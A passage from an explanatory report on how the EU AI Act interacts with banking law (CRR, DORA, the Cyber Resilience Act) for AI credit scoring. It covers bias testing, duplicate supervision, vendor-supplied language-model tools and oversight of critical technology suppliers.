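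The AI Act also gives banks a permission that financial law does not. To find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a bank needs to know which customers belong to it, and data protection law generally forbids processing such data. The Act allows it where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The bank must restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected. The 2026 amendments extended this permission from providers of high-risk systems to deployers and to other AI systems, so a bank could also use it for motor insurance pricing. A bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity may still have little data to analyse.

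### Human oversight, where the repetition is real

The case for relief is stronger for human oversight. Article 174 of the CRR requires a bank to supplement its model with human judgement and to look for errors caused by the model's weaknesses. The loan guidelines require overrides and a way to escalate doubtful cases. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system that people can understand, overrule and stop, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

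One trained credit officer could satisfy all of these requirements. The AI Act adds an explicit concern with automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends, but a bank whose staff never disagree with the model already fails to apply the human judgement the CRR requires. A bank may therefore have to show the same training records and override statistics under both laws, because no article lets compliance with one count as compliance with the other, though the extra cost is probably modest.

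### The fundamental rights assessment

Most private companies that use high-risk AI do not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty mainly on public bodies and private firms that provide public services, but it also names credit scoring and life and health insurance. Before first using the model, the Spanish bank must describe:

- the lending process in which it will use the model;
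- the period and frequency of use;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific harms they could suffer;
- how staff will oversee the model;
- what the bank will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

A bank's lending policies will already cover much of this, but the parts about the people affected and the harms to them are new. The only counterpart the EBA found is Article 6 of CCD2, which forbids lenders to discriminate against consumers in the EU on grounds such as nationality, residence, sex or ethnic origin. A lender may still offer different terms if objective criteria justify them.

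Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive bans discrimination in lending, but a bank doesn't have to record how its lending affects a poor district until an applicant complains or an authority investigates. Article 27 of the AI Act adds a duty to consider before launch whether people in that district might be refused too often, and to send the result to the market surveillance authority.

The fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 of the AI Act is a fairly weak obligation. Article 27 does not require a bank to change its model, whatever the assessment finds. No authority has to approve the assessment, and the bank may rely on an earlier one in similar cases. The Commission's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire, which a compliance officer could fill in without learning much. The duty in Article 10 to reduce biases has more force, so the assessment will matter most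 where the people who write it talk to the people who test the data.

### Cybersecurity and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves. It names attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or feeding a model inputs designed to cause errors. Complying with DORA does not count towards this duty, although DORA already requires the bank to protect and test its technology.

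The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a 2024 regulation whose main duties start in December 2027, requires the makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to build it securely and fix its weaknesses. Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the CRA is deemed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Lawmakers copied this rule from the CRA into the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find. Article 42 also recognises certificates under the EU's general cybersecurity schemes, but it does not list DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for the financial sector.

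The difference has a technical reason. Under the CRA, the maker signs a declaration about one product, which can be accepted under the AI Act to the extent that it covers the same requirements. DORA imposes duties on the firm, so complying with it does not produce a document showing that a particular credit model can withstand manipulated inputs. According to the CRA's preamble, makers should also consider corrupted training data and similar attacks when they assess a high-risk AI system. DORA's rules are general, though a bank could choose to include such attacks in its DORA tests.

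The CRA covers products supplied on the market, so a scoring model that a bank builds for its own use probably falls outside it. A software company that sells a similar model can use its CRA declaration to show that it meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Oddly, the bank has to show this separately, even though it has had to comply with DORA since January 2025.

Financial firms have lobbied on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) mostly to be exempted from it. AFME's *Guidance on the interplay between DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is a July briefing from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a trade body for large banks, to the Commission, which must issue guidance on how the two laws fit together. In another paper, AFME describes the CRA as the first product law to apply to financial services, although the AI Act, which also treats software as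 a product, is four months older. AFME says the CRA brings new authorities, different bodies for incident reports and terms that do not suit intangible services. AFME wants the Commission to exempt every product that falls under DORA. Schlüter's *Comments on the Commission guidance* asks for the same on behalf of German banks.

The industry cites as its precedent NIS2, the EU's general directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, which gives way to DORA in finance. But NIS2 and DORA both cover how an organisation protects itself, while the CRA covers products in other people's hands, such as a banking app on a customer's phone. AFME concedes that DORA is not product regulation but argues that firms still face double regulation, because DORA already covers a bank's systems from development to retirement, including how the bank handles vulnerabilities.

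AFME's argument is convincing on incident reporting, where it asks for relief at a minimum, because a bank gains nothing from reporting the same failure to two bodies. But a complete exemption from the CRA would also affect compliance with the AI Act. Article 42(3) of the AI Act is currently the only route by which compliance with a cybersecurity law counts towards the Act, and it covers only systems within the scope of the CRA. Exempt financial firms would lose that route unless lawmakers added DORA to Article 42 at the same time.

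### What the overlap costs

The best-known cost figures are forecasts from 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify conformity. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated in a study for the Commission that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

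These figures are estimates that are not specific to finance, and lawmakers changed the text afterwards. They still suggest how much Article 17(4) saves the bank by sparing it most of the quality management system. On the Commission's highest figures, five credit models would cost the bank €72,500, well under half the lowest estimate for a quality management system. However, the per-model figures look low for credit scoring if the bank has to gather new data to test for discrimination, which is work that the CRR does not already require.

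The recitals to the 2026 amendments, which draw on more recent experience, say that the compliance burden was heavier than expected but give no figure. They attribute this to the same delays that led lawmakers to postpone the high-risk duties, and do not list overlap with financial law as a cause. If this is right, a bank's largest avoidable expense so far has been preparing for unfinished requirements, and an exemption for duplicate duties would not have saved it much.

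The cost of duplication will be difficult to measure even after December 2027. The ECB held workshops on AI with 13 banks in 2025, and about half of them had already set up dedicated AI policies or committees, according to Linklaters. Some of the banks were preparing for the AI Act, but the ECB would expect a bank to control its models in any case. When one committee does the work required by both laws, there is no obvious way to divide its cost between them.

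## Can one credit model satisfy both the AI Act and the bank supervisor?

A bank cannot satisfy two authorities that require the same credit model to be built differently, although it can handle duplicate reporting by writing a report for each. Such a conflict is most likely at banks with approved internal models, because they use closely related estimates to decide whether to grant a loan and to calculate the capital they must hold against it.

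### How an internal model works

An internal model estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) within the next year. The bank sorts borrowers into risk grades and gives each grade a PD based on how often similar borrowers have defaulted. Suppose the car loan applicant falls into a grade with a PD of 3%, and the bank expects to lose 45% of what she owes if she defaults. The CRR's formula then requires about €500 of capital for her €10,000 loan, compared with €600 under the standard approach. With a PD of 2%, it would require about €460.

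The bank's validators check whether the model ranks borrowers correctly and whether its PDs match the defaults that follow. A model can do well on one check and badly on the other. If it predicts default rates of 2% and 4% for two grades that default at 4% and 8%, it ranks them correctly but the bank holds too little capital. If it predicts the average default rate for every borrower, it gets total defaults right but the bank cannot tell a good borrower from a bad one.

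The use test in Article 144(1)(b) of the CRR requires that the ratings and estimates behind a bank's capital calculation also play an essential role in approving credit and managing risk. Without it, a bank could show its supervisor optimistic estimates and base its own lending decisions on realistic ones.

### The ECB's example

The AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but not the calculation of capital. In its March 2026 opinion, the European Central Bank warned that the use test links the two. The prudential supervisor would assess the internal model, the market surveillance authority would assess the scoring model, and the bank could receive conflicting guidance. The authorities would probably also assess the models at different times. A bank might therefore change its scoring model to satisfy one authority and learn a year later that the change had weakened its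 capital model.

The bank could use one model for both purposes, which the Commission's draft guidelines would make high-risk. Or it could keep two models and feed the score into the capital calculation. Only the scoring model would then be high-risk, but any change to it would also affect the bank's capital. Separating the models completely would make the use test harder to pass, because the bank would rely less on its capital model when it lends. Relying on that model more would make it more clearly high-risk.

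The ECB wants market surveillance authorities and banking supervisors to coordinate and exchange information, but it concedes that this would not completely remove the root cause, which is that they have different mandates and priorities. They could agree on all the facts about a model and still ask the bank for different changes.

Before the AI Act became law, *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* (Clancy, 2024) reported a policy-maker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's regulation of model risk. The ECB's opinion does not cite a bank that has received contradictory guidance, and the high-risk duties that could lead to such guidance do not apply until December 2027.

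The EBA's conclusion that the two frameworks are largely complementary and the ECB's concern can both be right, because the EBA compared legal texts while the ECB was concerned with how authorities will apply them. Both laws let a bank choose from a wide range of acceptable models, and the authorities may prefer different ones.

### A postcode that predicts default

The figures in this example are invented. A bank receives 10,000 loan applications, 8,000 from the ethnic majority and 2,000 from a minority. It has enough money for 6,700 loans of €10,000 each. Its model uses the applicant's postcode, and the bank tests the effect of removing it.

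| | With the postcode | Without the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants approved | 5,600 (70%) | 5,480 (68.5%) |
| Minority applicants approved | 1,100 (55%) | 1,220 (61%) |
| Difference in approval rates | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Reliable majority applicants refused | 27% | 29% |
| Reliable minority applicants refused | 42% | 36% |
| Defaults among the 6,700 borrowers | 165 (2.5%) | 185 (2.8%) |

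"Reliable" applicants are those who would have repaid. A real bank never learns this about the people it refuses, so it would have to estimate these two rows.

Removing the postcode halves the difference in approval rates, but the model ranks borrowers less accurately and 20 more of them default. At a loss of 45% per default, the extra defaults cost the bank €90,000 on €67 million of lending. The change also harms some members of the minority, because the bank lends to 120 more of them but 14 more end up in default.

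The original model is not obviously biased. In both groups, 15% of the people it leads the bank to refuse would have defaulted, and in both groups the bank refuses 75% of future defaulters. The difference comes from the applicants' actual default rates, which are 6% in the majority and 9% in the minority. If *p* is a group's default rate, *v* is the share of refused people who would have defaulted, and *c* is the share of future defaulters whom the bank refuses, then:

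share of reliable applicants refused = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

Suppose that in both groups 15% of refused applicants would have defaulted, and the model refuses 75% of the applicants who would default. It then refuses 27% of reliable applicants in the majority and 42% in the minority, because the groups have different default rates. As long as those rates differ and the model makes mistakes, a bank that equalises the first two measures cannot also equalise the refusals of reliable applicants, so it has to choose which kind of equality matters most. The AI Act requires the bank to look for and reduce biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't say which measure to use.

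The two authorities would probably ask different questions about the same test.

| Subject | Market surveillance authority | Prudential supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The postcode | Why keep it if it accounts for half the difference in approvals? | Why remove it if it helps predict defaults? |
| The 20 extra defaults | Is the model still accurate enough for the people it scores? | Has the bank raised its PDs to match? |
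| Other data | Could other data narrow the difference at a lower cost? | Is there enough history to show that the other data predict defaults? |
| Evidence | Results for each ethnic group | Results for each risk grade, over several years |

The prudential supervisor would have little reason to object to the extra losses if the bank corrects its estimated probabilities of default, because the capital formula adds only about €10 per loan at the higher average default rate.

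A change in the mix of borrowers would be a better reason to object. Suppose that, after the bank removes the postcode, 1,000 of its borrowers live in districts where 5% default, while 2.4% of the others default. The model gives both groups an average PD of 2.8% and correctly predicts 185 defaults in total. If competitors still use postcodes and turn away people from these districts, more of them will come to this bank. If their number doubles to 2,000 and total lending stays the same, the model will still predict 185 defaults, but about 211 borrowers will default. The bank could raise its PDs as a precaution, which supervisors call a margin of conservatism, or monitor these districts separately without using the postcode to refuse anyone.

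The market surveillance authority could not simply order the bank to approve both groups at the same rate, because neither the AI Act nor EU discrimination law requires this. Under EU law on racial equality, a lender may use a neutral criterion that disadvantages a minority if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would probably be about whether using the postcode is necessary.

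The bank could satisfy both authorities by replacing the postcode with a record of whether applicants paid their rent and bills on time. Suppose it then approves 5,500 majority applicants and 1,200 minority applicants, and 170 borrowers default, five more than with the postcode. The difference in approval rates falls to just under nine percentage points. Neither authority gets the best possible result by its own measure, but neither would have a strong legal reason to reject the model.

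Whether such a replacement exists depends on the bank's data. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2022), in *Fairness in credit scoring*, compared methods of reducing bias on real lending data and found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost. They measured the cost in lost profit, which does not show how accurate the PDs would be in a recession. The ECB's opinion does not quantify the trade-off.

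### When the bank turns to machine learning

A bank could also try to recover the lost accuracy with a more complex model, which may find patterns that a regression misses. In July 2025, the ECB added a section on how banks may use machine learning to its guide to internal models, which sets out how it interprets the capital rules (ECB, 2025). The section aims to ensure that banks can explain such models adequately and that the models' performance justifies their complexity, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). The ECB kept these expectations when it updated the guide again in June 2026, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

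The expectation that banks can explain their models supports the AI Act's aims, because a bank that understands how its model works can more easily find and remove a source of bias. The expectation about performance could conflict with those aims. Suppose a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, ranks borrowers no better than the old regression but halves the difference in approval rates. The bank would have a good argument for it under the AI Act, but might still have to persuade the ECB that fairer lending counts as better performance.

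### Testing for bias with sensitive data

To produce the table of approvals, the bank would have to use the AI Act's permission to process data on ethnicity, a "special category" in data protection law. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can compare its results for men and women without special permission.

The permission is now in Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU added in July 2026. Banks can already use it to prepare for the high-risk duties, and a bank with a separate capital model may use it to test that model too. But neither Article 4a nor the rest of the Act requires a bias test for a model used only to calculate capital.

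Some conditions in Article 4a are awkward for a model that a prudential supervisor will later inspect. Validators usually want to be able to repeat a test years later, but the bank must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The bank can keep the totals for each group, as in the table, because they do not identify anyone. But if the difference in approvals grows again as the applicant pool changes, the bank will need to obtain the data again and record why this was strictly necessary.

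The bank must also prevent "other parties" from accessing the data. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the data sets used to develop a high-risk system, but Article 4a doesn't say whether a prudential supervisor counts as another party. A supervisor who doubts the bank's reasons for removing the postcode may therefore have to rely on the totals.

### Changing a model under two sets of rules

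The capital rules and the AI Act both distinguish between small and large changes to a model, but they define a large change differently. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

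In March 2026, the EBA proposed amendments to the 2014 rules that would reduce the number of "material" changes to credit models, which need the supervisor's permission. The amendments would take effect only if the Commission adopts them. Under the 2014 rules, removing a variable such as the postcode can by itself require permission. The draft would normally require only two months' notice for this, during which the supervisor could object. The table compares the draft with the AI Act.

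| Change | EBA's draft rules | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the postcode | Notice two months ahead, or permission if the ranking changes fundamentally | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| Replacing a regression with a random forest | Permission | Probably a new assessment |
| Recalibrating the model on better data | Notice two months ahead, or permission if capital requirements fall sharply | No new assessment if the bank planned for it |
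| Using the model for a new type of loan | Permission, unless the bank shows that the model's data represent these loans and stays below the numerical thresholds | New assessment if the purpose changes, or if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |

The bank itself sets the point at which a change in the ranking becomes fundamental, but the draft also has numerical thresholds. A bank needs permission for a change to the model that reduces risk-weighted loans, and therefore capital requirements, by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% of the whole banking group's total for credit risk. When the bank extends the model to other loans, the 1.5% threshold still applies, but the 15% threshold instead measures how much the new loans add to the risk-weighted total that the model already covers. Removing the postcode in the example raises the capital requirement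 slightly, so it would not reach either threshold. Adding a variable that sharply reduced lending to a minority but left capital requirements unchanged would not reach them either, so the market surveillance authority would have to find that problem.

A bank can reduce the burden by describing its yearly recalibration in the original conformity assessment and showing that the model will still comply afterwards. The recalibration is then not a substantial modification. It is also the kind of routine maintenance for which banks will generally have to give notice rather than seek permission, according to the EBA (2026). The heaviest procedures under both sets of rules would then apply mainly to redesigns.

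The largest euro-area banks also now wait less time for permission. According to the ECB (2026), since 1 October 2026 a bank has been able to use a materially changed model soon after it submits a complete application, provided its internal control function has credibly confirmed that the model meets the requirements. If the new model produces lower risk weights, the bank may not go below 98% of the old ones until the ECB has investigated on site. The ECB can still make a bank wait in sensitive cases. In 2025 it carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models, more than 90% of them after requests for a first approval or a material change.

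This should reduce the time that banks spend lending with models they already want to replace. However, it could worsen the timing problem described in the ECB's opinion. Suppose that in 2028 the bank removes the postcode, completes a new conformity assessment and starts using the model within weeks. A year later, ECB inspectors find that the PDs are too low in some districts and demand a correction. If the correction is a substantial modification, the bank must repeat the conformity assessment. When the ECB investigated before the launch, the bank could meet both authorities' requirements in a single redesign.

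Under the EBA's draft, a bank applying for permission to change its model would have to explain why it is changing the model and how the change affects the ranking of borrowers. If the bank is removing a variable to reduce bias, the prudential supervisor would at least learn this from the application.

### The grace period for existing models

Article 111(2) keeps existing models outside the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. This grace period applies to "operators", a term that includes both providers and deployers. The 2026 amendments clarified that once a software company has lawfully supplied a scoring system to one lender before the deadline, it may keep supplying the same system to others, as long as the design stays the same. A lender could therefore buy a credit scoring system in 2030 that has never gone through a conformity assessment.

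The Act does not define a significant change in design. Recital 177 treats it as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but the definition of that term depends on what the provider planned for in the original conformity assessment, and a model in the grace period has never had such an assessment. The definition leaves unclear whether the bank's yearly recalibration counts as planned, and how a change can affect compliance with requirements that the model never had to meet. The market surveillance authority will have to decide which changes are significant.

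The grace period's incentive to leave old models alone works against the efforts of the ECB and the EBA to make updates easier. This incentive is an inference from the rules. The recitals to the 2026 amendments present the grace period as a way to give providers time and clarity, and the ECB's opinion does not discuss it.

Few banks would probably freeze a model just to avoid the AI Act. The CRR requires a bank to review its estimates at least once a year, and a supervisor can order it to correct a model that has become inaccurate. Keeping an old model can also cost more than compliance, which would come to €14,500 per system on the Commission's highest figures from 2021. If an ageing model lets through 20 more defaults, as in the example without the postcode, the bank loses €90,000. The incentive to freeze a model is stronger where compliance costs much more than the Commission estimated,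 or where a small lender has only a few hundred loans and so would lose little from a slightly worse ranking.

This will most likely affect the timing of redesigns. A bank that plans to redesign its scoring model has a reason to finish by 1 December 2027, and the ECB's faster procedure makes this easier for banks with internal models. The redesigned model could stay in service for years without the bias checks that the AI Act would have required if the bank had launched it after that date.

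## Who answers for an AI system that a bank buys from someone else?

The Spanish bank could buy a new scoring model instead of redesigning its own. Suppose a software firm sells it a loan-assessment tool that reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements and gives her a score from 1 to 100. The tool passes the documents to a large language model made by another company, and the whole service runs in a cloud company's data centres. The bank signs a contract only with the software firm.

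The tool scores people for credit, so it is high-risk under the AI Act. The software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The company that made the language model has separate, lighter duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The cloud company has almost no duties if it only rents out computing power.

DORA instead treats the software firm as the bank's technology supplier, and the model maker and the cloud company as that supplier's subcontractors. The bank stays responsible for what it outsources, so if the tool wrongly refuses the car loan applicant, the bank has to answer to her and to its supervisor, even if the fault lies in a model it has never dealt with directly.

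### What the bank must arrange under DORA

The bank itself first decides whether the tool supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm its finances or interrupt its services. DORA's heaviest duties depend on this decision. For a bank that lends online, assessing loan applications almost certainly counts.

Article 28 requires the bank, before signing, to check that the software firm is suitable, look for conflicts of interest and confirm that the firm meets appropriate security standards (reproduced on Springlex, a website of EU financial law, 2022). Article 29 also requires the bank to consider whether it could replace the firm and whether it already relies on the same firm or its affiliates for other services.

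Article 30 requires a written contract that describes the service completely (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, 2022). The contract must also state where the supplier processes data, how the bank recovers its data if the supplier goes bankrupt, and when the bank can terminate. For a critical function, it must set measurable service levels, let the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier, and give the bank a transition period when it leaves. The bank then records the contract in a register of its technology suppliers, along with the subcontractors on which a critical service depends. Supervisors collect these registers every year.

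Under a 2025 DORA regulation, the software firm must monitor its subcontractors and, for critical functions, get them to grant the bank and its supervisor the same inspection rights that the firm does. The EU financial authorities' draft would also have required the bank to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, but the Commission removed that article because it went further than DORA allowed.

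DORA does not oblige an ordinary supplier to accept any of these clauses, so a bank that cannot get them has to do without the tool. A large bank can probably make a small software firm sign, but a small bank has little chance of changing a global technology company's standard terms. In Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a supervisor wrote that some banks were behind in renegotiating supplier contracts and planning for disruptions, and announced on-site checks.

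### What the bank can find out about the tool

From December 2027, the software firm must give the bank instructions for use that state how accurate the tool is, when it is likely to fail, how staff should oversee it and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The software firm must also keep much fuller technical documentation for the authorities, but need not show it to customers.

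Article 53 requires the model maker to give companies that build on its model, such as the software firm, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, including the type and origin of the training data. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and makers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The bank would have a right to this information only if it built its own system on the model.

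Article 25(4) requires the software firm and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the software firm will receive. In July 2026 lawmakers extended this duty to suppliers of AI models, according to the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. During the negotiations, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to make breaches punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. But the bank is not a party to the agreement and cannot enforce it.

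| What the bank needs | Who has it | Can the bank demand it by law? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use, with accuracy and known limits | Software firm | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Full technical documentation | Software firm | No, unless the bank becomes the provider |
| Inspection of the software firm | Software firm | No, but DORA requires the bank to get this right by contract |
| Information on the language model's training data and weaknesses | Model maker | No, only the software firm can |
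| Inspection of the subcontractors | Model maker and cloud company | No, the software firm has to secure it in its own contracts |
| Warning before the language model changes | Model maker | No, it depends on the contracts |

Missing documents are most serious if the bank also uses the score to calculate capital under the internal ratings-based approach. Under the CRR, the bank must document the model even if the vendor keeps its method secret, and must still convince its supervisor that the bank meets the requirements.

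The bank can make up for some of the missing information by testing the tool. It can run the tool on several thousand old applications and compare the scores with the borrowers' later repayment records. This would show whether the tool ranks people well and whether it refuses one group more often than others. It would not show why, and the bank would need the software firm's help to correct any problem. Buyers outside the EU face the same difficulty. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) notes that vendors may withhold information to protect intellectual property or security, or because the contract gives the customer too few rights.

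### When the buyer becomes the provider

A buyer takes on all the duties of a provider, under Article 25(1), if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although the contract can leave the duties with the original provider.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

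The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. Suppose the bank's credit officers use a general chatbot to summarise loan files and then start asking it which applicants to refuse. If the bank adopts this as its practice, it has probably turned the chatbot into a credit scoring system. It must then meet all of a provider's obligations, including bias testing and CE marking.

The original provider must normally give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put that prohibition in its terms of use, leaving the bank with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them. The exception seems fair to a company that never offered a credit tool, but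 it leaves the bank with no realistic option except to stop using the system this way.

Under the duty to help, the software firm must hand over the loan-assessment tool's technical documentation if a bank relabels the tool as its own and takes over the provider's duties. A bank that uses the tool under the software firm's name has no right to the documentation, and few banks will want to become providers just to get it.

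### Replacing a language model in a hurry

Under DORA, the bank needs a plan for leaving the software firm without interrupting its lending. The software firm may also have to change model makers. Suppose the model maker withdraws its model at 30 days' notice, and the software firm switches to a competitor's. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 past applications, the two models lead to the same decision in 940 cases. The new model refuses 35 people whom the old one accepted and accepts 25 whom the old one refused. The bank then has to find out whether the 35 have something in common, such as payslips from a foreign employer.

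Switching the tool to another model is probably a substantial modification under the AI Act, so the tool needs a new conformity assessment before it can score more applicants. The bank also has a duty under DORA to keep a critical service running. It can meet both duties if the software firm tests a spare model in advance and includes the switch in its original assessment, as a bank can do with its yearly recalibration. Only the software firm can take these steps, so the bank should ask for them in the contract.

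### How many firms depend on the same suppliers?

Each bank assesses its own dependence, which can hide how much the sector depends on one company. Suppose ten banks each buy a loan tool from a different software firm, and six of those firms use the same language model. A failure of that model would interrupt lending at six banks. The authorities can detect this by comparing the banks' registers, provided the banks have recorded the model maker as a subcontractor.

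The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, surveyed British financial firms in 2024. Among the firms that responded, 75% already used AI, and third parties supplied about a third of the uses, according to Okoro and Radeljić. That share was 17% in the 2022 survey. The three most frequently named suppliers accounted for 73% of all cloud suppliers named, 44% of model suppliers and 33% of data suppliers.

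These percentages show how often firms named a supplier but don't measure how much they relied on it, and they predate much of the growth in generative AI. They still suggest that the supply of cloud services was more concentrated than the supply of models. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it.

Dependence has probably grown since. Nearly nine in ten of the largest euro-area banks now use generative AI, The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported after a speech by ECB president Christine Lagarde. The article also describes the risk that firms relying on similar models will react in the same way. This risk applies to lending as well as trading. An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can normally try another, but if both banks use a model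 that misreads foreign payslips, both may refuse her because of the same error.

*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) attributes about a third of failures in information and communication technology (ICT) to third parties. The figure comes from the EU authorities' first annual overview of major incidents. It covers every kind of technology, so it is weak evidence of how often AI models fail.

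### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Under DORA, three EU authorities designate and oversee critical third-party providers: the EBA, EIOPA and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which covers financial markets. They use the registers to identify candidates, assess them with national supervisors and let the companies respond before deciding, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists the four criteria:

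- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect the financial system;
- how important the firms that depend on it are;
- how heavily each part of the sector relies on it;
- how easily firms could replace it.

In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical third-party providers. Insurance Journal (2025) named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. The list also includes SAP, which makes business software, and Bloomberg, which sells financial data, but no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

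One of the three authorities leads oversight of each company. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a company obstructs an inspection or withholds information, the lead authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A company that rejects a recommendation does not face these penalties, but it must explain its refusal, which the authority can make public. As a last resort, supervisors can require financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with the company.

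That last power may be hard to use against a cloud company on which hundreds of banks run their payments, because ending the contracts could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. Risk managers also doubt how far EU regulators can control foreign technology companies, according to WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. DORA gives the authorities some leverage, because it bars financial firms from using a critical non-EU provider that has not set up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. The authorities also have few staff for this work. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two per company, though national authorities add staff to the teams that examine each one.

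Designation could also weaken a bank's position in negotiations. Morgan Lewis expects that designated companies may cite regulators' direct oversight of them as a reason to offer customers fewer controls.

### Will AI developers be next?

On 2 December 2026 the authorities held a conference in Paris on how DORA's oversight was working, probably the event that the EBA lists as *The first two years of DORA Oversight*. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials indicated specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, the joint director of oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but the article paraphrases him without quoting him, so it is hard to tell how firm he was. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026)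 also describes the remarks as a signal that oversight could eventually reach these companies. The officials gave no timetable and announced no designations.

EIOPA describes a procedure that lets a supplier apply for designation without waiting for the authorities to act. The supplier pays a fee of €50,000 and should receive an answer within six months of a formal application. A designated AI developer could tell banks that financial authorities examine how it manages risk, which might help it sell to them.

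The framework already covers some use of these models indirectly. Banks can rent models from OpenAI or Anthropic through the cloud platforms of designated companies, and supervisors can examine how those companies handle subcontractors. This indirect coverage does not apply when a software firm buys directly from the model maker.

Designation would help with only part of the bank's problem. The overseers would check whether an AI developer manages security, outages and subcontractors well, which could make a sudden loss of the language model less likely or less damaging. DORA does not require them to check whether the model treats loan applicants fairly or reads payslips accurately. Designation also would not give the bank a right to see how the model works.

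### Britain regulates four suppliers

Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties, but a ministry, the Treasury, decides which companies it covers, generally on the financial regulators' recommendations. HM Treasury (2024) expected each case to take about six months. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Unlike the EU authorities, the British regulators can make binding rules for the companies and enforce them. Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*.

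As in the EU, the oversight is narrow. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), it covers only the resilience of the services that the companies provide to British financial firms, and those firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury in January 2026 to designate the major AI and cloud providers. The Treasury designated only cloud companies. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the designations and said that the government might one day need to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury expects to designate more suppliers but says the total will stay small.

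All four British-designated companies are also on the EU's list, so both British and EU authorities examine them. In January 2026 the EU authorities signed a memorandum of understanding with the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA to coordinate this work and share information. The EU authorities first checked that British confidentiality law protects shared information as well as EU law does. Such memoranda do not normally bind the signatories, so if British regulators find a weakness at a cloud company, the EU authorities are not obliged to act.

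### Credit bureaus

Many banks buy credit scores from a bureau, either instead of or as well as buying a tool that produces them. A bureau collects records of people's debts and missed payments and sells lenders estimates of how likely each person is to repay. Its scores can determine the outcome of thousands of applications a day, although the bureau doesn't lend money or hold deposits.

For this reason a bureau may fall outside EU financial supervision. DORA's list of financial firms, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, includes credit rating agencies, which assess companies and governments that borrow on the markets, but not bureaus that score consumers. A bureau that sends scores to banks online is probably one of their technology suppliers, so it should appear in their registers. The authorities could designate it if enough banks depended on it. Unless they do, DORA affects the bureau only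 through the clauses that banks negotiate.

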